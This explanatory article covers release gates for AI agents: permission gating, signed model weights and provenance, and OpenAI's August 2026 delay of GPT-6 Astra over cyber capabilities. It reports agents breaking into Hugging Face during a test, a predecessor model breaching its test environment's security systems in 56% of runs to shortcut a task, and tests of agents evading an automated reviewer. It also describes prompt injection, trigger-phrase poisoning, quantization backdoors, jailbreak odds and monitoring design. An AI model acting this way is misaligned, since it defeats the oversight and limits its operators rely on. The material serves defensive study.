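# Release criteria for AI agents: capability gating, provenance controls and continuous behaviour verification

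## What has to be decided before an AI agent is released

An AI agent is a software system in which a model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out through tools. While a chatbot only answers with text, an agent can also search a database, change a record, send an email or pay a bill, and it may take dozens of such steps before a person looks at the result. Release criteria are the conditions an agent must meet before its developer gives it to users. Capability gating covers what the model is able to do and what the agent is allowed to do. Provenance controls cover where the components came from, and continuous behaviour verification covers how the assembled system acts, both before release and for as long as it runs.

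Developers took these ideas partly from ordinary software engineering, where new code must pass automated tests before it ships, and partly from the policies AI laboratories use to decide whether a new model is too dangerous to release. People in the two fields use some of the same words for different things, especially "capability".

### The parts of an agent

A hypothetical company wants an agent to handle billing complaints. The agent reads invoices, compares them with what the customer says, and may issue refunds. It works through two connectors, which are components that link an agent to an outside service or data source. One fetches invoices from the accounting system, and the other sends refund orders to the company's payment provider.

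The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the components of such a system. The model reads the complaint and works out what to do next. Its written instructions set out its role and the refund policy. Memory stores information between steps or between customers, such as the fact that this customer had a refund last month. Tools are the individual operations the model can call, such as "fetch invoice" or "issue refund". Connectors supply these tools, often over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. The system also has policies and controls (access rules, filters and points where a person must approve an action) and a log of what the agent did.

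A developer releases a combination of parts, any of which can change while the others stay the same. A release manifest lists the exact versions of the model, prompts, tools, policies and tests that are released and rolled back together. Without one, test results quickly lose their meaning, because a good score for an invoice agent with last month's refund connector is weak evidence about the same agent with this month's. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, asks for evaluation evidence tied to one configuration.

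The company with the invoice agent probably built very little of it. It may well use a hosted model, which a provider runs and the company reaches over a network, and both connectors may come from other firms. Other organisations therefore hold much of the evidence the company would want about those parts.

### From model to running service

A developer trains a model or takes one from a laboratory, then builds the agent around it. Staff use the agent internally, then a small group of users tries it, and if the results hold up it becomes a live service. Questions of release come up at every stage, including the first. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, should continue without structured safety documentation. Under that proposal, a release gate can apply before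 the model is finished.

Laboratories also treat use by their own staff as a deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. In research, closed-off computing environments called sandboxes contain the model. In internal deployment, the company tests the model's alignment and watches its behaviour closely. In external deployment, misuse at scale also becomes a concern. Treating internal use as a deployment makes particular sense for agents, because an agent on a company's internal network can delete files or leak data before the company releases it to customers.

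For a company that buys its model, the work starts with assembling the agent. The World Economic Forum's playbook divides this work into three phases, each ending in a gate: design and assessment, preparation and deployment, and monitoring and improvement. Before live use, the agent runs in a sandbox that mirrors the real environment but prevents irreversible actions. The invoice agent, for example, would use a dummy payment service that records refund orders but moves no money. The playbook acknowledges that a sandbox cannot reproduce all the complexity of production. This is the main argument for a staged rollout, in which a small group gets the agent first and access widens only if the results stay acceptable.

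A staged rollout can limit which systems and tools an agent can access, as well as who can use it. IMDA describes how GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, introduced two coding agents in October 2025. At first, only GovTech employees could use them, without MCP connectors and only for systems that had lower levels of data access and were outside critical infrastructure. During that phase, the agency built central logging and a list of permitted connectors. It then began widening access, starting with developers in other agencies, followed by outside contractors.

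A developer who retires an agent has to revoke its credentials and hand its tasks to a person or a successor agent. Otherwise, its automated actions may continue unsupervised.

### What makes a gate

A release gate is a point in development that a system may pass only if stated evidence meets a stated threshold. Its four parts are the evidence, the threshold, the person or program that decides, and the consequence of the decision. A gate needs all four to work. A team that measures its agent's error rate every week but has never agreed what rate would stop a release is only monitoring the agent, because it has no threshold.

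The World Economic Forum's gate between design and deployment requires a written profile of the agent that covers its scope, its permissions, the technical control behind each permission, and the tests it will have to pass. Both the owner of the deployment and the person accountable for its risk must approve the profile. Otherwise, the team goes back to the earlier steps.

The release decision can also be automated. AWS's guidance *Agent lifecycle and deployment processes* describes pipelines that block a release when task accuracy or the rate of made-up facts gets worse than a set threshold, and that restore the old version when an alarm goes off in production. AWS puts this at the fourth of its five maturity levels. At the second level, pipelines run little more than basic code tests.

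The most exact version comes from Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, who wrote the gate as a logical formula over a signed release manifest. A candidate is eligible only if all of the following hold at once:

- the signature on the manifest is valid and the manifest has not expired;
- the list of blocking findings is empty;
- access controls, monitoring, rollback, security and approval each have a "ready" mark;
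- in each of six risk domains, among them cyber misuse and fraud, the measured risk q is no higher than a fixed bound β, so that q ≤ β.

A candidate must meet every condition, so a very low fraud risk cannot make up for a cyber risk above its bound, as it could if the gate used an average. Eslamimehr also proves that the rule is monotone, meaning that tightening a bound, adding an unresolved finding or letting the manifest expire can never make an ineligible candidate eligible. Any failure keeps the candidate offline. The controlling software may restrict a live system or roll it back, but it cannot approve itself or alter the thresholds. The proofs are about the design, and Eslamimehr specified the signing, review and rollback services but did not run them in production.

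A formula like this needs numbers, and some evidence is not numerical. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* bases its risk assessments on model evaluations, outside research, consultation with experts, monitoring of released models and investigations of serious incidents. Someone has to weigh these together. Evidence can also be missing because a test crashed or an automated grader returned nonsense. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), which describes a gate for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, handles this with four outcomes: promote, manual review, block and "not evaluable". If the only outcomes were pass and fail, a crashed test would have to be recorded as one of them, and a team under deadline pressure would probably choose pass.

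### Three families of criteria

Capability gating covers what the model could do and what the agent is allowed to do. Provenance controls check whether each component is the one the developer approved and came from the source the developer believes it came from. Behaviour verification checks what the assembled agent does, in test scenarios and later in use. The table gives one criterion of each kind for the invoice agent, with invented figures.

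| Family | Evidence | Threshold | Who decides | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gating | Trial refund orders above $200, sent without an employee's approval | The access rule blocks every one | Finance manager | The agent may read invoices but gets no refund tool |
| Provenance controls | Publisher and digital fingerprint of both connectors | Exact match with the approved versions | Installation program | The program refuses the connector |
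| Behaviour verification | Repeated runs on 100 test invoices, some containing hidden instructions to pay a stranger | No payment to a stranger; wrong refunds below an agreed rate | Release program; product owner reviews failures | The old version stays in service |

No row makes another unnecessary. The $200 limit caps the damage from a single mistake, but an agent could pay $150 to everyone who complains without exceeding it. A matching fingerprint or a publisher's signature shows that the connector is the approved one, but the approved one may have been harmful from the start. The behaviour tests cover only the situations someone thought to write down.

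The hidden instructions in the test invoices simulate prompt injection, a real kind of attack in which an agent follows commands contained in text it reads as data. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, that meant a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything. The invoice agent reads documents and complaints from outside all day, so it needs this test more than an agent confined to internal records.

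The evidence required therefore depends on what the agent does. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists evidence by type of agent. For agents that read untrusted content, it lists the success rate of attacks together with the amount of useful work done under the same permissions. Both are needed because an agent could resist every attack on refunds by refusing all refunds, including legitimate ones. For agents that need human approval, it lists how much the reviewers have to read and how many errors they still miss.

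Qi and colleagues add that a gate should test the process as well as the outcome. If the invoice agent pays the right amount without checking whether the customer has already had a refund, a test of the steps will catch the missing check, but a test of the final amount will not. The agent could then pay the same refund twice when a customer complains a second time.

### Two meanings of "capability gating"

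In a laboratory's safety policy, a capability threshold is a level of model ability at which stronger safeguards are required before work or release continues. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. Such a finding applies to the model, regardless of which agent is later built on it.

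People who build and run agents often use "capability" to mean the actions an agent may take. IMDA calls this the action-space, determined by the agent's tools and its permissions on them, and gives "authority" and "capabilities" as other names for it. So the same word can refer to a model's skill at breaking into networks and to an agent's permission to issue refunds. A permission gate is a rule, enforced outside the model, that fixes which tools and actions an agent may use and when a person must approve. Each gate applies to one deployment, so two agents with the same model can have entirely different gates. The World Economic Forum wants a separate authorization for each workflow, even where the underlying agent is the same.

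"Outside the model" is the important part of that definition. If the instructions forbid refunds above $200, the model may misread the rule, or a clever prompt may lead the model to ignore it. An access rule in the payment connector blocks the refund regardless of the model's output. IMDA prefers enforced rules wherever a developer can state the limit exactly. Its example is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the total bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks any action outside the authorized limits.

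An agent's permissions can also vary by type of request. Dayos, a company that automates office software, scored each type of request to its IT support agent by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

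A developer needs to check both an agent's abilities and its permissions, because each affects how well limits on the other work. Low ability is no protection if permissions are loose. A mediocre model with an unlimited refund tool, for example, can empty an account. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is also harder to hold behind a permission gate, because the gate is software too.

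### Why ordinary release rules do not carry over unchanged

Much of ordinary release practice still applies to AI agents. *Shift-Left Governance for AI Agents* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft developer blog, describes automatic checks at four points: when a programmer commits a change, when colleagues review it, when the program is built, and when it ships. These checks catch real problems for agents, such as a typo in a policy file that silently switches off every prohibition. But they inspect only code, packages and configuration, so an agent can pass all of them and still behave badly.

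One reason is that an agent may read the same invoice twice and take different steps. Ordinary test practice assumes that a program that handled an input correctly once will do so again. If the invoice agent issues a wrong refund in one run out of fifty, a single test run will miss the fault 98% of the time, and twenty runs will all miss it about two times in three. IMDA therefore advises developers to repeat each test and to vary the inputs slightly. Developers need statistics to work out how many runs are enough.

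Agents also fail in ways that unit tests, which check one piece of code at a time, cannot detect. When Google and several Singapore agencies tested agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard, one task was to fill in applications for social assistance while leaving out irrelevant personal details. In a significant number of cases the agent included them anyway, sometimes because it classified them as relevant. AWS warns that changes to prompts or tools can also cause regressions, cases where the new version does worse than the old one, and that these reach users because unit tests would never catch them.

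Outside changes can also affect an agent. One of the rules in mosiddi's post is that developers fix the exact version of every software package, so that no update is installed without review. This works for files the developer holds, but a hosted model runs on its provider's machines, and the provider can change it. A remote connector can also change after the developer has approved it, while keeping its name and address.

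Approval therefore has to lapse when the agent changes, and the developer has to decide in advance which changes count. Under Eslamimehr's strict rule, a material change revokes admission, and the candidate needs new tests and new signatures. IMDA matches the review to the change, with a light review for a reworded prompt and possibly a full one for a new model or more autonomy. The graded approach takes less work and is probably the one most companies can keep up, but it relies on somebody judging correctly that a change is small, and even a reworded prompt can alter an agent's behaviour considerably. Both rules also depend on somebody knowing that a change took place. If the payment provider updates its connector overnight and tells no one, the invoice agent goes on issuing refunds under an approval given for the old connector.

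## Signed model weights: NVIDIA's model catalogue

A developer who downloads a model, instead of calling one on a provider's machines, has the files and can check whether they have changed. The company with the invoice agent might download its model from NGC, chip maker NVIDIA's online model catalogue. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes there since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

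The download is a folder of several files. The weights are the numbers that training produced, and their files can be very large. NGC's copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 takes up 131 gigabytes. Nobody can read the weights and tell how the model will behave. The tokenizer splits text into the pieces the model works with, and the configuration, which a person can read, holds settings such as the number of layers.

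This makes tampering hard to spot. Google (2025), which developed the signing software with NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer, notes that a model usually passes through several hands. One team trains it, another adapts it to a task, and a third builds it into an application. Between these steps, the model is stored on a model hub, a site for downloading models. An attacker who gets into the hub or a company's systems could change the weights, add a backdoor (behaviour that appears only on particular inputs) or hide a program that runs when the model loads. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) report in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that researchers disclosed roughly a hundred models with malicious code on Hugging Face, the main public hub, in February 2024.

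### From files to a signed manifest

NVIDIA uses a format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents the format for the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The signing program first computes a hash of every file, which is a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. With the common SHA-256 method, the hash is 256 bits long whatever the size of the file. The same contents always give the same hash, but changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Finding two different files with the same hash by trial and error would take around 2^128 attempts.

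The program then writes the file names and hashes into a list, called the manifest, and signs it with a private key that the publisher keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits this exact manifest, but cannot use that key to produce a new signature. The program saves the result in a separate file next to the model, so the model's own files don't change.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that the format uses a signed list so that users can check files one at a time and still confirm that they belong together. If the publisher signed each file separately, a user could combine the weights of one version with the tokenizer of another, and every file would pass. If the publisher instead computed one hash over the whole folder, a user who needed only part of it would have to download and check all of it.

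NVIDIA signs a model after training and packaging, just before publishing it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by CoSAI, an industry coalition whose members include NVIDIA and Google, recommends adding a first signature as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model between training and publication. A signature added at the end cannot reveal such a change. For a model that NVIDIA did not train, such as Llama 3.1, its signature shows only that the files match NVIDIA's release. Users need evidence from Meta to know whether they also match Meta's release.

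### Keys and identities

In key-based signing, a publisher signs with the same private key for a long time. Customers check NVIDIA's signatures with the company's certificate, a file that ties a public key to its owner. Under the published instructions, they download the certificate from NGC, which also supplies the models and signatures, so an attacker in control of that site could in principle replace all three. A careful developer would keep one trusted copy of the certificate and use it to check every later download.

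A long-lived key is also worth stealing, because a thief can sign malicious models with it until somebody notices. Keyless signing is meant to remove that risk by using a new key that exists for only a few minutes. It relies on Sigstore, a set of open-source tools and services. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how it works for models. The signer logs in through an existing account, such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to the new key. The certificate stays valid only long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log, where anyone can check them after the certificate has expired.

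IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore and tells users which IBM email address to expect as the signer. The risk is that someone could take over that account and sign a bad model in IBM's name. The log would contain the entry, but IBM would have to be monitoring the log to notice it.

### Three files and four downloads

Suppose the invoice company downloads three files, `weights`, `tokenizer` and `config`, with a signed manifest, and its policy accepts only NVIDIA as a signer. The verification program checks the manifest's signature, recomputes the hash of each file on the disk, and compares the hashes with those listed in the manifest. It also has to check the signer against the company's policy, a step CoSAI puts first. The table shows the results for four invented cases.

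| What the company received | Signature fits the manifest | Files match the manifest | Signer approved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's files, untouched | Yes | 3 of 3 | Yes | Load |
| One digit changed in `config` | Yes | 2 of 3 | Yes | Refuse |
| `config` changed, and its new hash written into the manifest | No | 3 of 3 | Yes | Refuse |
| `config` and manifest changed, then signed again by a stranger | Yes | 3 of 3 | No | Refuse |

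Red Hat tried something close to the second case with a small Granite model. After the model was signed, the tool reported "Verification succeeded". When the tester deleted the configuration file and ran the same command again, the tool reported "Signature mismatch". That wording is a little confusing, because the signature still matches the manifest, but the folder no longer does.

In the fourth case the signature is cryptographically valid, so only the list of approved signers protects the company. Almost anyone can open an account and obtain a Sigstore certificate, so a valid signature from an unknown signer provides very little assurance. The tool's command for checking a Sigstore signature therefore includes the identity the user expects.

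The manifest also has to cover every file that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates, the files that wrap a user's text before the model reads it. Publishers often sign only the weights or the packaged program and edit the templates later. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack.

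### Who runs the check

NVIDIA supplies the signatures, but each customer decides whether to verify them, which signers to accept and what to do if verification fails. A signed catalogue therefore works as a release gate only if the customer enforces verification. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an add-on that does this for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. The operator specifies the model's location and expected signer. The add-on verifies the model files before a program that uses them starts, and blocks the program if verification fails.

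The add-on was still alpha software when Sigstore introduced it. It checks a program only if the program has a particular label when Kubernetes creates it, so a team that forgets the label runs an unchecked model. A stricter company would refuse to start any unlabelled program that loads a model.

### Records of how the model was made

A manifest of hashes does not record how the publisher trained the model. CoSAI wants publishers to add attestations, which are signed statements about a component. An attestation might record that a model came from a given process and given inputs, or that it reached a certain score on a test. The signature identifies who made the statement, so users know whom to stop trusting if the statement turns out to be false.

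Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a framework for software build provenance, meaning records of which system built a program and from what source. A company can use these records to refuse programs from unknown build systems. The framework fits models less well, since the closest thing they have to a build is a training run. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a model may descend from several others made in different organisations, and that SLSA cannot represent this lineage. Repeating a training run also does not reproduce the same weights bit for bit, so a developer can verify who signed a training record but cannot check the record by rerunning the training.

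An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of what went into a model, such as datasets, base models, licences and software. When a dataset or package turns out to be bad, the inventory helps a company find which of its models are affected, but it is only as reliable as whoever filled it in. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) notes that the two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, provide no cryptographic verification of the lineage they describe. Sharif's proposal, an individual draft for internet standards, links signed records in a chain from the training data to each answer the model gives. Every record contains the hash of the one before it, so nobody can replace a record without breaking the chain.

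*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) turns such records into conditions for admitting a model. It separates training claims, which cover the data, code, software environment and run settings, from release claims, which cover the file format, any embedded code, the results of security scans and tests, and the permissions the model needs, such as network access. Each training claim carries a signature and the hash of the model it describes, so nobody can attach a good record to a different file. A gate then reads the claims and allows, quarantines or blocks the model.

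In Tan and colleagues' walkthrough, a team takes a model from a public hub. The model has no known signer, and its file format can run code when it loads. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing, so someone can convert it to a safer format or obtain a signature. If the company also has a sandbox, it can load the model there, and the gate would block the model if it unexpectedly tried to reach the network. Quarantine is useful because a strict rule would block nearly all public models for lack of records. The paper presents a design and a plan for testing it, so it is not yet known how often the gate would stop harmless models.

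### Weights that unlock only for an approved program

Signing lets a user check the model, while a Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) lets the model's owner check the program that will run it. The owner needs this when it wants to keep its weights confidential but a customer wants to run the model on the customer's own machines, next to the customer's own records. *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (Agentic AI Foundation, September 2026) explains the proposed WCM specification, which is open and has not yet reached version 1.0.

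The provider locks the weights with a key, and a custodian runs the service that hands the key out. Together they sign a manifest that identifies the weights and lists the approved serving programs. The list identifies each program by its measurement, a cryptographic identifier of the exact software. The program runs inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area that isolates it from other software on the machine. It gets the key in four steps:

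1. The key service sends a new challenge that works only once.
2. The program returns signed evidence of its measurement, tied to that challenge, so that a copy of old evidence is useless.
3. The service compares the measurement with the approved list and checks that nobody has revoked the approval.
4. The service seals the key so that only the program that supplied the evidence can read it.

In the foundation's demonstration, a request with the approved measurement released the key. A second request with a different measurement failed with the reason "measurement not in accepted_measurements". The demonstration used simulated hardware evidence and a placeholder key, so it tested the decision rule but not the protection of real weights. An approved program can still export the weights if it has a function for doing so.

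Such an arrangement would make the invoice company dependent on the provider and the custodian. A security update to the serving program would change its measurement, and the new version could not unlock the model until both had approved it.

### How common these records are

NVIDIA and IBM sign their own models, and HiddenLayer lists Google's hub Kaggle as an adopter of OMS. On Hugging Face, where anyone can publish, even unsigned information about models' origins is sparse. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1,922,385 models there. Only 7.1% declared their training datasets, and 29.6% named a base model, though a model trained from scratch has none to name. An earlier survey of 159,000 models, cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found training datasets for 14% and licences for 32%.

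Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, examined the 97,940 models, out of 2.9 million, that had more than 100 downloads. They used a program to build a bill of materials for each model from whatever its publisher provided. Every required field was present, but those fields do little more than identify the model and satisfy the file format. Even for these more popular models, information on limitations, responsible use and environmental impact was weak or missing. A company that required only a valid bill of materials would therefore accept almost any of them.

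Counts of signatures are harder to find. *Conjunctive Poisoning* describes signing of the whole bundle as rare on open hubs, which is a judgement about common practice. Figures for ordinary code give some idea of how quickly signing spreads. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits (recorded changes to source code). Only 0.02% of the signed commits used Sigstore or the related certificate standard X.509. Sigstore has had more uptake among software packages. It recorded 46 million signatures within 13 months of its release in 2021, according to *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), and major package sites have since adopted it. Signing seems to spread when the distribution site builds it in, as NVIDIA has done.

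Even when a publisher signs its weights, many users run copies that the signature does not cover. Full-size weights need expensive hardware, so people download quantized copies, which store each number with fewer bits. Third parties usually make these copies and can sign them, but a signature would show only who made the copy, and a dishonest maker can sign a doctored one.

The remedy would be to repeat the compression and compare hashes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format, in August 2026. Of the 198 with usable files, none recorded everything needed to repeat the compression. The format has no field for the compiler and processor settings that affect the result, so some of this information was bound to be missing. They also tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories that disclosed more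 than usual. Using only the published information, they failed on every file of the most common type. After they worked out two missing settings, seven of the eight files came out identical on one type of processor and five on another. The problem is therefore largely one of record-keeping. One compiler setting made the results agree on all the platforms they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

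### A faulty model still verifies

Suppose someone secretly adds examples to a model's training data that teach it to approve any refund when the complaint contains a certain odd phrase. The publisher doesn't know this, so it hashes the finished weights, signs the manifest and releases the model. Verification succeeds on every download because these are the files the publisher released. Google says the guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. Sharif cites 2025 research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of different sizes.

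Behaviour tests can miss such a fault if nobody tries the phrase. They can also miss a fault that appears only after compression, because an attacker can prepare weights that behave well at full size and badly once quantized. Liu and Tsai acknowledge that repeating the compression doesn't help, since nobody tampered with the compression itself, and Sharif cites a success rate of 88.7% for attacks of this kind. The invoice company should at least run its behaviour tests on the compressed copy it intends to use, even if the publisher has already tested the original.

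Defenders of signing accept that it does not make a model safe. CoSAI asks publishers to combine it with testing, and argues that signed records make a bad model quicker to trace. Once someone finds the refund fault, the hash identifies the exact version. Every company with a release manifest can search for that hash, find the agents that use the model, and restore the previous version. Investigators can then use training records to find the poisoned data and other models trained on it. The Sigstore project aims to automate much of this work.

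This is a good reply for a company that keeps complete records of its own systems. It is much weaker on public hubs, where a search for a faulty model's descendants stops at the first one that names no base model. A similar problem arose with LAION-5B, an image dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that when the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in the dataset, nobody could list all the image generators derived from it.

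An ordinary signature helps trace a model but doesn't let the provider stop it from running. A withdrawn model still passes verification on the invoice company's machines until the company itself blocks that version. Under a Weight Custody Manifest, the serving program must renew its authorization at set intervals, and must stop and erase its key if the authorization lapses. A provider could use this to withdraw a faulty model from every customer.

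## A capability threshold that delayed a release: GPT-6 Astra

A developer can verify every file of a model and still not know what the model can do. AI laboratories therefore test for dangerous abilities before release, and in August 2026 these tests delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The results suggested that Astra might find unknown flaws in well-protected software and break in without human help. OpenAI paused part of its work on the model, tightened security, and released it just under four weeks later, with the most advanced hacking functions unavailable to most users.

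OpenAI made this decision under its own *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy first published in December 2023. The framework deals with severe harm, meaning events that kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The policy also covers agents that go substantially beyond earlier systems, including those only OpenAI's staff use. Some of these practices exceed what the law requires, as OpenAI (2026) points out, so the company is largely free to change them.

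### The High and Critical levels

The framework has two capability thresholds in each area. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger. The table gives the cybersecurity rules. An exploit is a working method of attack through a software flaw, and a zero-day is a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about.

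| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, *or* automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Find zero-days and build working exploits of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, *or* devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal |
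| During development | Security controls, such as protection of the weights; for large-scale staff use, safeguards against the model misbehaving | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
| Before release | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

A model reaches the Critical threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find security flaws and prove they can be exploited, as a very good security researcher would. The second is that it can run a whole operation, so that if told to steal a company's customer records, it would work out the steps itself.

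OpenAI can keep developing a model that reaches the High threshold while building the safeguards needed for release. Development itself becomes dangerous at the Critical threshold, because someone could steal the model or it could escape its training environment.

Testing starts with automated evaluations. For each one, OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. To draw out as much capability as they can, testers use the model's highest settings, the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since users may later find ways to improve its performance. If the scores are inconclusive, internal or outside experts can investigate further.

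The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company who judge whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may reject the advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

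### From warning to release

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

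OpenAI was already tightening security because its AI agents had broken into the systems of the model hub Hugging Face during a hacking test that did not involve Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. It was still holding back its largest planned training run. It now required a stronger sandbox for any program that ran model-written code, and it had rearranged its networks so that breaking through one barrier would not by itself give access to the internet.

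The new monitoring uses small detectors to examine the model's internal activity at every token, the unit of text a model produces. The detectors pass suspicious cases to larger and more expensive AI investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing in cases of doubt is a sensible default when a model may be good enough to hide what it is doing. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

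OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was the first to reach the Critical level, and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It released Astra two days later. At launch, users could ask for defensive work such as secure code review, but OpenAI blocked the model from creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and members of OpenAI's Daybreak programme for trusted users were to follow.

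OpenAI delayed the release because it suspected Astra was Critical, and by the time it confirmed this, the safeguards were ready. OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is debatable. The 2025 framework called for halting further development until the company had specified a Critical standard, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August it still described the update as future work. Meanwhile, some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls.

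If the controls announced in August count as the standard, OpenAI did roughly what the rule requires, since it paused the work that fell short and continued the rest. But it seems the company should have written the standard before it had a model to apply it to, because a company with a nearly finished model has an obvious reason to choose a standard the model can meet, and thresholds exist largely to prevent this.

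### Evidence that the model was Critical

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working exploits for known flaws. The answers may have been in its training data, which makes the score weaker evidence of its ability. The Critical threshold also concerns unknown flaws, which ExploitBench does not cover.

OpenAI therefore built a newer set of 20 recently disclosed, high-severity flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra managed to run code of its choice through these flaws much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less text to do it. During the test it also found two zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, and used them as part of an attack. OpenAI said it was reporting both to the software's maintainers. These discoveries probably matter more than the scores, since the first Critical condition describes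 finding and exploiting unknown flaws.

Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that, once the browser opened a single HTML file, escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

The first condition requires success in "many" critical systems, but OpenAI's published examples come from browser software and one operating system. Browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily attacked and best-defended programs, so it is reasonable to expect that a model that can break them can break others, though this is a judgement that a test score could not have settled.

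### Evidence that the safeguards were sufficient

OpenAI tested separately for two dangers. A criminal might use Astra to attack someone, or Astra might carry out an attack that nobody had asked for.

For the first, OpenAI used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests for help with hacking, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% is about one request in twelve. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through within eight tries:

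1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51

Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from each refusal and a model that resists one trick may resist similar ones. Still, the calculation shows why OpenAI does not rely on refusals alone. Separate programs called classifiers look for misuse in what users ask and what the model does, and accounts that seem risky get a version of the model that refuses more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also says that the company designed a similar set of jailbreak prompts specifically to defeat earlier models, so comparisons on such prompts favour the new model.

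To find out whether Astra would attack something on its own initiative, OpenAI gave it the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, another hacking test. In the simulated environment, a model could also take a shortcut by breaking into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI ran both models without active cyber safeguards, so neither figure describes normal use.

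Finding no attempts is more reassuring when there are more runs. No attempts in 20 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, while no attempts in 300 would lower that limit to about 1%. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

A related test started just after an automated reviewer had refused an action the agent proposed. The agent passed if it stopped or looked for a safer way to do the job. It failed if it retried a similar command or used a badly configured setting to avoid the review. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

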